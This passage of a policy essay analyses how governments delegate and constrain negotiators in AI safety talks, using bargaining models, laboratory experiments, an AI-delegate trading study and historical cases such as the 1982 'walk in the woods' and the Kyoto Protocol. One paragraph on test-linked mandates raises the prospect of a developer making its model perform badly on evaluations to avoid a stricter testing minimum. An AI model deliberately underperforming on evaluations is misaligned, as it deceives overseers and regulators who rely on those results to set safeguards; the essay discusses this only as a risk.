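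No mandate can prevent every inefficient outcome. Thereze and Vaidya prove that when two partners jointly own an asset and one of them makes the offers, no limits on those offers can guarantee that the asset goes to the partner who values it more. A mediator who hears from both partners can often achieve this if their shares are similar enough. AI safety talks rarely divide up an asset, but two governments that wanted to end their joint ownership of a testing centre might do better with a mediator than with carefully instructed negotiators.

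The model fits a government buying testing from developers better than it fits diplomacy. In the model, the counterpart chooses once from a menu and never makes an offer. The principal can also see which contracts the negotiator offers, so it need not worry about a secret deal between the negotiator and the counterpart.

### Starting with little authority

A principal can also change the mandate during the talks. Roger Fisher and Wayne Davis argued that a negotiator should start with little authority and gain more as the talks proceed ("Authority of an Agent: When Is Less Better?", in Mnookin and Susskind's *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, 1999).

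Early in a negotiation, neither side knows much about what the other wants. A negotiator with no power to promise 50 days can discuss that figure freely, because the discussion doesn't bind the principal. Once the talks have narrowed the options, the principal knows more about what it would be approving and can authorise a particular package.

This seems to conflict with optimal delegation, in which a principal should give its negotiator the most discretion when the principal knows the least. The conflict mostly disappears if we separate the freedom to explore from the power to commit. The Keller Center's *The Power of Autonomy in Complex Sales Negotiations* similarly separates authority over the issues from the freedom to start, leave and conclude negotiations without asking a manager, which some salespeople have. A government could let its AI negotiators arrange meetings and draft options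 from the first day, and give them the power to agree on a number of days only later.

One objection to phased authority is that the other side may not make its best offer to a negotiator who can't accept it, and may suspect a trick. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?* warns about negotiators who reveal at the end that they need approval from "upstairs" and then return to demand more. It recommends establishing how much authority the other side has before discussing the substance, advice it attributes to *Getting to Yes*, which Fisher co-wrote. Negotiators with phased authority can address this objection by explaining their limits at the start and saying when they will change.

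Another objection comes from *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021), which models talks that can last many rounds. In each round, a president either negotiates directly or sends a diplomat who knows more about what the agreement would cost to carry out. The foreign government makes all the offers. The diplomat helps by accepting only when the cost is low enough, whereas the president, who does not know the cost, may accept an expensive deal.

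As the diplomat rejects offers, everyone learns that the cost is probably high, and the president becomes more likely to take over and sign. The foreign government may then prefer to wait for the president. Kosterina finds that a diplomat can benefit the president only at the beginning of the talks. A principal that withholds authority at first could therefore waste the period when its negotiator is most useful.

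Kosterina points to the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, which made little progress while Iran's negotiators closely shared the Supreme Leader's preferences. The breakthrough came after 2013, under a less extreme president and a new foreign minister, and led to the 2015 agreement. This pattern fits the model, although other things also changed. The model is about who negotiates, not how far their authority extends, so it counts only indirectly against Fisher and Davis.

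Phased authority also takes time, because someone has to approve each increase. If each approval took three months, as approval of the EU's mandate for the AI convention did, three would take nine months.

### Fast progress and principals who are not experts

AI models can improve a lot in a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

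The EU signed the Council of Europe's convention about 21 months after granting the Commission its mandate. At METR's rate, models' time horizons would grow about sixtyfold in that time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and sixtyfold growth would not mean that models needed sixty times as much testing. But a cabinet that writes instructions at the start of such talks can hardly know how many days of testing will be right at the end.

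This uncertainty favours discretion. In *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, Laussel and Long (2019) prove that voters should set looser limits on a better-informed politician when they are less certain of the facts. The testing model gives the same result. With the bias still at 20 days, if the principal is sure that the right number lies between 30 and 70, its best mandate is a fixed 50, with a loss of 133. If the right number could be anything from 0 to 100, the best mandate is a floor of 20, with a loss of 293. Keeping the fixed 50 would raise that loss to 833.

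Fast progress can also make a floor too low. Suppose new models need more testing, and the right number of days is now between 40 and 140. The negotiator never wants fewer than 20 days, so the old floor of 20 has no effect, and the loss rises to 400, the same as under full discretion. Raising the floor to 60 would bring the loss back to 293. Fast progress in AI is therefore a reason to keep updating the floor as well as to give the negotiator more discretion. Principals can revise instructions during talks, but only as fast as their own procedures allow.

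The argument for a fixed minimum is that principals may be unable to judge whether their negotiator conceded too much. A minister who does not know whether 30 days is enough cannot tell whether a negotiator who agreed to 30 was too soft. Laussel and Long prove that voters should set tighter limits on a politician when they are less certain of the politician's bias. In their model, the politician may be biased in either direction, so voters need both a floor and a cap.

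In the testing model, the best floor is 20 days when the negotiator is certain to settle 20 days short. If the negotiator is instead equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 40 days, the average bias is still 20 days, but the best floor rises to about 28 days because the loss from a biased negotiator grows faster than the bias.

However, a fixed minimum protects only what the principal can specify. A negotiator who must get 30 days could still give way on whether evaluators may test a version of the model without its safeguards, and a minister might not notice. Instructions for AI talks would need minimums for access as well as time.

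Choosing a more expert negotiator may not help either. Anesi and Seidmann prove that when a negotiator's bias is moderate, some less expert negotiator with the same bias would serve the principal better. A negotiator who can't tell two situations apart can't exploit the difference between them. This is a weak reason to avoid experts, though, because it assumes that the principal can find someone with exactly the right gaps in their knowledge.

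### Tying instructions to test results

Conditional instructions are meant to preserve the protection of a fixed minimum while keeping it up to date. For example, a government could tell its negotiator to accept no fewer than 20 days of testing, or no fewer than 70 if an evaluation finds that the newest models can carry out serious cyberattacks. The minimum can then change with the technology without a new government decision, and the negotiator still has discretion above it.

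In the testing model, suppose an evaluation shows whether the right number is above or below 50 days. With a bias of 20, the best floors are 20 days for the lower half and 70 for the upper half. The loss falls from 293 with a single floor to 187. If the evaluation showed which quarter of the scale contains the right number, the loss would fall to 52, and the best mandate would be a fixed number for each quarter. A principal that learns more from an evaluation needs to rely less on the negotiator's knowledge.

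American trade law once used something similar. Congress added a "peril point" rule to some renewals of the president's tariff authority, including those of 1948, 1951 and 1958. As Bagwell and Amador describe it, the president had to send the Tariff Commission a list of goods before the talks, and the commission reported how far each tariff could fall without serious harm to American producers. The president could cut tariffs further, but had to explain the decision to Congress.

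Even this soft limit constrained the United States in the negotiations of 1961 and 1962. It felt unable to match a European offer of 20% tariff cuts, because going past the peril points would have hurt the president politically. In an AI agreement, a public testing institute could report the minimum safe testing period for each class of model, and negotiators could accept a shorter period only if their government published its reasons.

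Conditional instructions depend on an accurate evaluation. With floors of 20 and 70 days, a model that needs little testing but is put in the upper class by mistake causes a very large loss, because the negotiator must insist on at least 70 days. If the evaluation misclassifies more than about 9% of models, these two floors do worse than a single floor of 20. The principal could reduce the loss by lowering the upper floor, but this would give up some protection. If capabilities are getting harder to measure, as METR warns, that is a problem for conditional instructions too.

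Developers may also be able to influence the results. A developer that expects a high score to bring a 70-day minimum has a reason to make its model do badly on the test. The principal would need evaluators who do not work for the developer and have enough access to notice if it does this.

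## Using a negotiator's limits to win concessions

A floor protects a principal from its own negotiator, but it can also change what the other side offers. If the cautious side's negotiator really cannot sign for fewer than 60 days of testing, the hurried side must choose between at least 60 days and no agreement, and it prefers 60 days. The cautious side can therefore gain by setting a floor far above the 30 days it would accept if it had to.

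As the economist Thomas Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls coming up with this idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of a book on game theory.

Suppose both sides know that any number from 30 to 70 is better for each of them than no deal, and they are close to agreeing on 50. The hurried side knows that the cautious side would accept 45 rather than lose the agreement, so it has a reason to hold out for 45. But the cautious side has the same reason to hold out for 55, because it knows the hurried side would accept that. At any number in the range, at least one side could still concede more, and the other knows it, so their preferences alone don't determine where they will settle. If one side has made itself unable to concede, the other has to concede or lose the deal.

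To win concessions, a principal can give its negotiator instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them. It can also choose a negotiator who would suffer personally from conceding, such as a minister who has publicly promised to resign over anything under 60 days.

Putnam applied the argument to ratification. A smaller win-set, the range of agreements that a side could get ratified at home, makes agreement less likely, but it can improve that side's terms if agreement is still possible. Suppose the two sides always split the zone of agreement evenly and would settle at 50 days if neither were bound. If one side's legislature rejects anything under 50, the zone runs from 50 to 70 days and the settlement moves to 60.

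American negotiators have used the need for Senate approval to seek concessions. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, Putnam reports, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam thinks negotiators for an entrenched dictatorship have a weaker position, because they can't credibly claim that pressure at home rules out a bad deal. The other side can respond to such claims by demanding that a negotiator secure enough room to compromise at home before the talks start.

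### What makes a limit effective

The other side has to know about the limit. If the cautious side keeps its floor of 60 secret, the hurried side may offer 50 and plan around it, and the talks may fail before anyone discovers why. Disclosing the limit also preserves the government's right under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention to invoke it if its negotiator breaks it.

The other side also has to believe the limit is real. Every negotiator has a reason to understate how much they can concede, and Putnam notes that negotiators usually know their own domestic politics better than their counterparts do. A claimed limit is therefore plausible but hard to check, so a statute or a recorded vote is better evidence than the negotiator's word.

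The limit must be hard to revoke. If the talks break down over a floor of 60, the cautious side will want to lower it, since it would accept 30. If it can do so with one phone call, the hurried side can wait for that instead of conceding. The EU's directives for the Council of Europe's AI convention were fairly weak in this respect because the Council of the EU could revise them during the talks.

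Making a negotiator's floor (the minimum terms they can accept) hard to change conflicts with the need to update it as AI improves. A government that can easily raise its floor when models become more dangerous can probably lower it just as easily under pressure. Tying the floor to test results from an independent public institute would partly resolve the conflict, because the floor could then change with the evidence, but ministers couldn't lower it at will.

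A principal also has to guess how far the other side can go. Suppose the cautious side's minimum is 30 days and the hurried side's maximum is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 90. If the cautious side sets a floor of 60, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and it averages about 28 days above its minimum, counting a failure as zero. With a floor of 50, the talks never fail and it averages 30 days above its minimum. With no extra floor, it averages 20.

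### When both sides bind their negotiators

The last condition is that the other side has not also restricted its negotiator. In the earlier case, the limits are 30 and 70 days and both sides know them. Each side can send either a free negotiator or a restricted one. The cautious side's restricted negotiator cannot go below 60 days, and the hurried side's cannot exceed 40. Each side's gain is the number of days between the deal and its own limit, so a deal at 50 is worth 20 to each. The table gives the cautious side's gain first.

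| | Hurried side's negotiator is free | Hurried side's negotiator cannot exceed 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious side's negotiator is free** | 50 days (20, 20) | 35 days (5, 35) |
| **Cautious side's negotiator cannot go below 60** | 65 days (35, 5) | No deal (0, 0) |

Suppose each side must decide without knowing what the other has done, and call the probability that the other side binds its negotiator *p*. Binding one's own negotiator brings a gain of 35 if the other side stays free and nothing otherwise, or 35(1 − *p*) on average. Staying free brings 5*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which equals 20 − 15*p*. Binding is better when

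35 − 35*p* > 20 − 15*p*,

that is, when *p* is below 3/4.

This game has three equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In two of them, one side binds its negotiator and the other stays free, but each side would prefer to be the one that binds. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each side binds with a probability of 3/4. The talks fail whenever both bind, which happens 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. Each side's expected gain in this equilibrium is 8.75 days, compared with 20 if both sent free negotiators.

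The negotiators in this game are perfectly loyal, so better supervision would not help. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove a similar result for AI systems that act for different people. Even if each system fully shares its principal's preferences and always makes its best move, the only equilibrium can be far worse for the principals than another available outcome.

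Timing changes the result. If the cautious side visibly binds its negotiator first, the hurried side does better by leaving its own negotiator free, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing. Both sides therefore have a reason to act early, for example by passing a law before the talks open. If they pass their laws in the same month, they may discover too late that no deal can satisfy both laws.

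Limits that might not hold can cause a different problem, in which each side gains by trying to bind its negotiator but both end up worse off when both try. Suppose that each side's attempt works only half the time, and otherwise leaves its negotiator free. A side that tries gets an average of 27.5 instead of 20 if the other does not try, and 15 instead of 12.5 if the other does. Each side therefore does better by trying, regardless of what the other does. But when both try, the talks fail a quarter of the time and each side averages 15, whereas each would have got 20 if neither had tried. The same problem arises whenever attempts work less than three-quarters of the time.

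*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews theories of how commitments affect bargaining. In a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, chance determines whether a commitment succeeds, and in the only equilibrium both sides try to claim everything. In other models, each side can choose to back down by accepting a loss whose size everyone knows, and the two sides usually reach an efficient deal, with commitments affecting only how they divide the gains.

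Modest limits are much safer. If the cautious side sets a minimum of 45 days and the hurried side a maximum of 55, they still settle at 50. Each side has a reason to set a limit, because a side that does so alone gets a slightly better deal (the cautious side would get 57.5 days), but neither is worse off if both do.

A breakdown need not be permanent, since either government can issue new instructions, but approving them could take months.

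### Sending a sceptic to negotiate a shared good

A principal can get a similar advantage without setting any formal limit, by choosing a negotiator who cares less about the agreement than it does. This incentive arises especially with shared goods, which benefit countries whether or not they pay for them, such as research that would make AI models safer everywhere. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) explain in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, citing work by Habla and Winkler, that voters may want a representative who values a shared good less than they do, so that they can benefit from what others contribute.

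Suppose two governments plan a joint centre for testing AI models. Each testing team would be worth $6 million a year to each country, and a centre with *g* teams would cost *g*²/2 million dollars a year, because experts become scarcer as the centre grows. If the governments don't reach an agreement, no centre is built. The negotiators choose the size they think has the greatest net benefit, and divide the cost so that each sees the same gain for their own country.

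If both negotiators share their governments' values, they agree on 12 teams. The centre costs $72 million, each country pays half, and each gains $36 million.

Now suppose the first government sends a sceptic who thinks a team is worth only $2 million. The negotiators agree on eight teams, which cost $32 million. The sceptic values them at $16 million and will not pay anything towards the centre, so the second country pays for all of it. The second government can respond by sending a sceptic too, and in equilibrium both send someone who values a team at $3 million.

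| Negotiators | Teams | First country's gain ($ million) | Second country's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share their government's values | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| Only the first government sends a sceptic | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| Both send sceptics | 6 | 27 | 27 |

The centre is half the size both governments wanted. The talks succeed, unlike in the game with fixed limits, so outsiders might see only a modest agreement and conclude that neither country cared much about testing.

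The sceptic's advantage comes from side payments, which compensate a country for agreeing. Here the negotiators can use them to make one country pay the whole cost. If the rules required each country to pay half, a sceptic would save money only by shrinking the centre. A country that values each team at $6 million and pays half the cost would want exactly 12 teams, so both governments should send negotiators who share their values.

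Equal shares can reverse the effect when the countries want different sizes. If the negotiators tend to settle halfway between their preferred sizes, the country that wants a larger centre should send an enthusiast who will pull the compromise upward. But if side payments are banned, a country that would gain little from the centre may refuse to join.

Voting rules also matter. Suppose a centre costs $150 million and is worth $60 million to each of three countries. The third country proposes how to divide the cost, and no country can be charged more than $80 million. The first country has sent a sceptic who values the centre at $50 million, while the second country's negotiator values it at the full $60 million.

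If all three must agree, the third country can charge the first no more than $50 million, so the first country gains $10 million by sending a sceptic. If two votes are enough, the third country can win the second country's vote by charging it $60 million, and charge the first the full $80 million. The first country then loses $20 million. It would have done better to send an enthusiast willing to pay $61 million, because the third country would have sought that negotiator's vote instead of the second country's.

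A treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it, so negotiating an AI treaty is closer to deciding by unanimity, which gives governments a reason to send sceptics. Governments are more likely to have a reason to send enthusiasts to a body that can bind members that are outvoted.

People do not always elect sceptics. İriş and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) in which groups of nine chose one person to decide everyone's contribution to a shared good. Most groups elected someone who made all nine contribute the maximum. This is consistent with the theory, because the groups had no other side to take advantage of. It suggests the problem comes more from bargaining between representatives than from representation itself.

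### What happens when people bargain through delegates

Economists have tested parts of these theories in laboratories, usually with students and small sums of money. People who bargain face to face in experiments usually reach efficient agreements, but real-world bargaining often breaks down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suspected that this was because real bargainers usually act for someone else. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained in place of principals. This fits the evidence from property sales, where using an agent brought higher prices but more impasses.

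Clashing limits are only one possible reason for such losses. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (2009) models a group that elects a representative to bargain for it. In the model, conflicts between the group and its representative can make bargaining very inefficient, even when the two bargainers hide no information from each other.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegates in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegating was compulsory or optional. They were not using the delegate to make a commitment, so delegates must also help for some other reason. Perhaps people are less angry about a harsh offer when it comes through someone else.

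Responders did worse when they used a delegate and the proposer did not observe this. Proposers seem to have expected a delegate to accept tougher offers. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the same experiment, delegates helped either side when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. For responders, the benefit of delegating therefore depended on visibility, as Schelling's argument implies.

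Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment more directly, without delegates. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new opponent each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. The students played one of three versions:

- an ordinary ultimatum game
- a game in which the responder could first announce a minimum share and could not go back on it
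- a game in which both players could do this at the same time

Commitment helped responders, who by the final rounds were earning about €6 in both commitment games, compared with about €3.60 in the ordinary game. Their commitments averaged about €6.45 across the two commitment games, and the most common demand was an equal split. None demanded the €10 that theory predicts for a selfish responder who can commit, which would have left the proposer with €2.

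Once the players had gained experience, the proposers were not significantly worse off, because far fewer deals failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could. When both could commit, almost everyone ended up demanding €5 or €6, so their limits rarely clashed.

These results are more encouraging than the mixed equilibrium, in which talks fail more than half the time. The students behaved more like two governments that set modest limits of 45 and 55 days. But the students were dividing a known sum of money, so an equal split was easy to find, and they had many rounds to learn. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is, or how much testing costs, may not agree on what an equal split would be.

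Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum share and the penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible, yet many responders chose weaker commitments. Responders also ignored whether the proposer had already committed, which is how the two sides can end up with incompatible limits.

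### Delegates under pressure from home

The people a negotiator represents can restrict the negotiator without giving binding instructions. İriş and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 224 students in South Korea, using a shared good that was worthless unless the players contributed enough.

Four players or teams each had 120 laboratory dollars and together had to contribute at least 240. If they fell short, they had a 55%, 75% or 95% chance, depending on the round, of losing 90% of what they had kept. In half the rounds, the target was instead equally likely to be 190 or 290, and the players did not know which.

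In one version, each of the four players acted alone. In the other two, teams of three elected a delegate to decide for them and shared the earnings equally. In one of these versions, delegates decided in a separate room. In the other, their teammates sat behind them and sent written suggestions, which the delegates could ignore.

Delegation by itself made little difference. Groups with delegates in a separate room contributed about 17 laboratory dollars less in total than groups of individuals, a gap that could be due to chance. When teammates watched and sent suggestions, contributions fell by about 51 dollars, or about a fifth of the 240-dollar target, and this difference was statistically significant.

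The delegates mostly followed whichever teammate suggested the lower contribution. At least one teammate suggested contributing nothing in 93 of the 192 decisions, and the delegate contributed nothing in 63 of those. İriş and colleagues think the delegates may have feared blame for wasting their team's money if the group missed its target. They judged it unlikely that teams had strategically elected uncooperative delegates.

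A minister's warning against spending money on testing while rivals do nothing might affect an AI safety negotiator in a similar way. This pressure would not bring the concessions Schelling described, because the delegates contributed at the same time and could not show one another their teams' messages. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the messages from that of having teammates in the room. And it involved no bargaining over terms, so it is better evidence of how much countries might promise than of how they would divide the burden.

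### Evidence from real talks

Evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. Schelling spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations after joining the Marshall Plan, and recalls that they continually confirmed his idea that limits on a negotiator's authority can win concessions. But he already believed this when the talks began, so he may have been more likely to notice the cases that supported it.

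The Panama Canal talks fit the theory in some ways. The Senate approved the treaties in 1978 with one vote more than it needed, so the American warnings about ratification were true. We do not know what Panama would have obtained without those warnings.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, which he used to support his approach, because he relied on microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War. This criticism does not affect the logic of the testing example, but it weakens the claim that the logic explains how governments behave in a crisis.

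The "peril points" that limited American tariff cuts are another difficult case. They seem to have met Schelling's conditions fairly well, since they rested on a public law and were politically damaging to exceed. Yet in 1961 and 1962 they hindered American negotiators instead of helping them win better terms. Each side in a trade deal wins concessions by offering its own, so a limit on what a negotiator can give may also reduce what they can get. The same could happen in AI talks if one government wanted longer testing abroad but could not offer it at home.

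Both sides had limits in the Council of Europe's dispute over whether its AI treaty should cover private companies. The United States threatened not to sign, and the EU wanted the treaty to be consistent with its AI Act. The American threat probably won a concession, since the EU had wanted to cover companies by default and the final text lets each party choose how to address companies' activities. But the EU kept the right to apply its own law, and neither side had to abandon its main limit. The negotiators avoided choosing between the two positions by letting each government decide for itself, which weakened the common obligation.

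### When the delegate is an AI system

A government or company could also use an AI system to help it negotiate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied how people use such help when bargaining. They recruited 243 people online and put them in groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each person privately valued the colours differently, so the right trades could make everyone better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

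- An adviser recommended a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the person had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the person could not change or veto it.

People could decide on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see whether they had.

Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people without AI help achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, while the adviser and coach made little difference. The evidence for the delegate's benefit is only suggestive. If the delegate had no effect, the chance of seeing such a large difference would be about 3%, or 10% after correcting for Zhu and colleagues' testing of three kinds of help.

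When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of participants nevertheless picked the adviser and 19% the delegate. Many who liked the adviser valued keeping control. Participants changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% changed their offers after receiving comments from the coach.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filtered out some of the AI's better proposals. But part of the difference may simply be that people with the adviser or coach had less time to think, because the AI took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025 that is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models might make better offers, but it is less clear that people would be more willing to accept them unchanged.

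For treaty talks, the experiment suggests only that a principal who insists on revising every proposal may lose some of the benefit of a skilled negotiator, whether a person or an AI system. Unlike a chip trader, a cabinet has to answer to voters, live with the agreement for years and bargain with the same governments again, so it would still have good reasons to keep a veto.

The experiment does not test whether an AI delegate can win concessions by being unable to retreat. Its users could not veto a move once they had delegated it, but the other players did not know an AI was involved, so they had no reason to concede to it. The delegates had no minimum terms that could conflict, and nobody had to ratify the trades. If two governments openly gave AI negotiators incompatible fixed limits of 60 and 40 days, the talks would fail however well the systems bargained, unless someone at home could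 change the limits.

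## Supervising negotiators and approving what they agree

However carefully a principal sets its limits, it still has to find out whether the negotiator is keeping to them, and it may want a chance to refuse the result. Governments have six main controls, listed here in the order in which they usually come into use:

| Control | What it catches | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy | Effect on credibility |
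|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting back | Drift from the instructions, if the reports are honest | Hours or days | More people at home know the details | Little |
| Observers in the delegation | Offers and hints that the reports leave out | More argument inside the delegation | Each observer's office knows the details too | The other side may wonder who is in charge |
| Approval of each concession | A bad concession, before anyone offers it | Days or weeks each time | Officials at home learn the fallback positions | The other side may want to talk to someone more senior |
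| Recall | A negotiator who keeps ignoring instructions | Weeks or months while a successor learns the subject | A dismissed negotiator may talk | Earlier offers come into doubt |
| Signature subject to confirmation | A package that looks bad as a whole | Usually weeks | Ministers and their staff see the full text | The other side has made its last concessions without a firm promise in return |
| Ratification | A deal that lacks the support it needs at home | Months or years | The text usually becomes public | Weak before the vote, much stronger after it |

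The obvious weakness of reports is that the negotiator writes them. A negotiator can leave out a hint that the other side would accept better terms, but an observer who heard the hint can report it.

A government may also appoint an observer to win support at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, describe how President Carter tried this in the SALT II talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. To placate Henry Jackson, a hawkish senator, the administration let Jackson's protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the military chiefs in the delegation. This gave Jackson a well-informed ally but did not commit him to supporting the treaty. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

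Approving each concession separately gives a principal the most control during the talks, but the delays add up. Suppose two sides start at 30 and 70 days and take turns moving five days at a time until they meet at 50. If each of the eight concessions needs two weeks for approval, the two sides spend 16 weeks waiting, long enough for AI models' time horizons to double at the rate METR reports.

### The walk in the woods

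In November 1981, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. President Reagan opened with the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s and older missiles. According to ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a set of interviews with American officials, the American delegation's original instructions were to present this proposal and go home if the Soviets refused it. Someone added a phrase telling the delegation to listen to the Soviets as well, which kept the talks going.

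Paul Nitze, who led the delegation, had plenty of senior observers from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the arms control agency. He had recruited them and told them to leave if they were only going to agree with him. But none of them were with him in July 1982, when he went for a walk outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and showed him papers outlining a compromise. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, and the Soviets would reduce their SS-20s.

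Nitze had not cleared the papers with the White House or the State Department. He later said that the president had authorised him to "explore" any possibility of significant movement. But according to a White House memo quoted in *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, he had "gone far beyond his instructions". There is less evidence about what Kvitsinsky's instructions allowed.

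Nitze reported back quickly, phoning the head of the arms control agency, Eugene Rostow, the next day and briefing White House officials within two weeks. Thomas Graham, a member of the delegation, recalls that Reagan was at first well disposed towards the package and that the military chiefs favoured it. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, had been away. When he found out, he got the defence secretary to ask for another meeting, and Reagan then turned the package down. The Soviets also rejected it, and Rowny, who was by then leading separate talks on long-range weapons, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that they did so first.

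The need for approval at home stopped the deal before either government had promised anything. People still disagree about whether that was a good result. Graham thinks the package would have settled the matter on very favourable terms. Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, thought it would be too hard to verify, and that abandoning the zero option would betray allies who had backed it at American insistence. In 1987 the two countries did agree to eliminate all these missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. But Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power did much to make that treaty possible, and nobody could have counted on that in 1982.

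Reagan did not recall Nitze, and by March 1983 was himself offering an interim deal short of zero. But Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that in November 1983 Soviet ambassadors told five European governments that Nitze had proposed cancelling the whole NATO deployment in return for a cut to 120 SS-20s. The Soviets had in fact made that offer, and Washington had just instructed Nitze to reject it. Nitze's reputation for going beyond his instructions may have made the story more plausible.

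### Blair House

The walk in the woods produced only an outline, whereas the European Commission and the United States completed an agreement on farm subsidies in November 1992 at Blair House, the American president's guest house. The agreement ended a deadlock that had held up the Uruguay Round of world trade talks for years.

The Herald reported during the talks that the French government would oppose any deal that went beyond the European Community's existing farm reform. After the deal, France said the Commission had exceeded its mandate. The Commission maintained that the deal was compatible with the reform, and most member governments supported it.

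France could still threaten to veto the wider trade agreement, so it did not need to win the argument about the mandate. In September 1993, the farm commissioner, René Steichen, insisted that there would be no renegotiation and that the Commission was only seeking "clarification" (Los Angeles Times, 1993). By December the United States had accepted changes in France's favour.

Final approval thus gave France a second chance to bargain over terms it had failed to block during the talks. The further bargaining took another year, and the Americans had to make more concessions for a deal they thought they already had. A government that expects this has good reason to hold back some concessions during the original talks.

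### Unwilling or unable

Putnam contrasts involuntary defection, in which a government cannot get its promise approved at home, with voluntary defection, in which it could keep the promise but chooses not to. A government that promised 50 days of testing but secretly let a favoured company stop after 20 would be defecting voluntarily.

Voluntary defection and failure to ratify need different remedies. The threat of losing future deals can prevent voluntary defection by a government that expects to need its partners again. That threat does much less when the negotiator wants to deliver but lacks the votes. It then helps more to check whether the votes are there before signing, or to wait for the other government to ratify before carrying out one's own commitments.

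Putnam's examples include the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to abolish it. By the Bonn summit of 1978, governments were paying close attention to whether negotiators could deliver what they promised. The other leaders worried more that Carter would be unable to keep his promise to free oil prices than that he would cheat on it. American officials had to convince them that Carter's domestic opponents limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise.

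A government that doesn't want an agreement may also pretend that it can't get it approved. Its partners can look at how hard it tried, for instance whether it submitted the agreement at all and whether it offered opponents anything for their votes.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how hard this can be to judge. On 25 July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. This non-binding resolution opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. That December, governments adopted the protocol, with targets for rich countries but none for developing ones. The United States signed it in November 1998, but President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in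 2001.

Clinton's failure to secure ratification looks mostly involuntary, whereas Bush rejected the agreement by choice. Approval would have required votes from about two-thirds of a Senate that had just objected unanimously, although Clinton did choose to sign a text that clearly failed to meet the Senate's conditions.

The resolution told everyone the Senate's position more than four months before the final text, as an early control should. The limit was public and credible, but it did not win the concession the Senate wanted, because developing countries preferred a protocol without the United States to one that bound them. The resolution also did not stop American negotiators from shaping the protocol. They pressed for emissions trading, which the other governments accepted and which remained in the protocol after the United States left.

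### American routes for an AI agreement

An American president could make an international AI agreement in four ways:

| Route | Approval needed | What it binds | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The country under international law, and sometimes people and companies at home without further legislation | By giving the notice that the treaty requires; the Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress must agree |
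| Agreement approved by act of Congress | Majorities in both houses and the president's signature | The country under international law, and people and companies at home as far as the act provides | Perhaps by giving notice, but the act stays in force until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within powers that the constitution or Congress has given | The country under international law, with limited effect at home | By following the agreement's own terms, without a vote |
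| Political commitment | None required by law | Nobody legally | By announcing it, or simply by stopping |

The United States completed nearly 16,000 international agreements between 1946 and 1999 but submitted only 912 of them to the Senate as treaties.

The two-thirds vote makes a treaty harder to join than to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after six months' notice, without asking Congress. When members of Congress challenged Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

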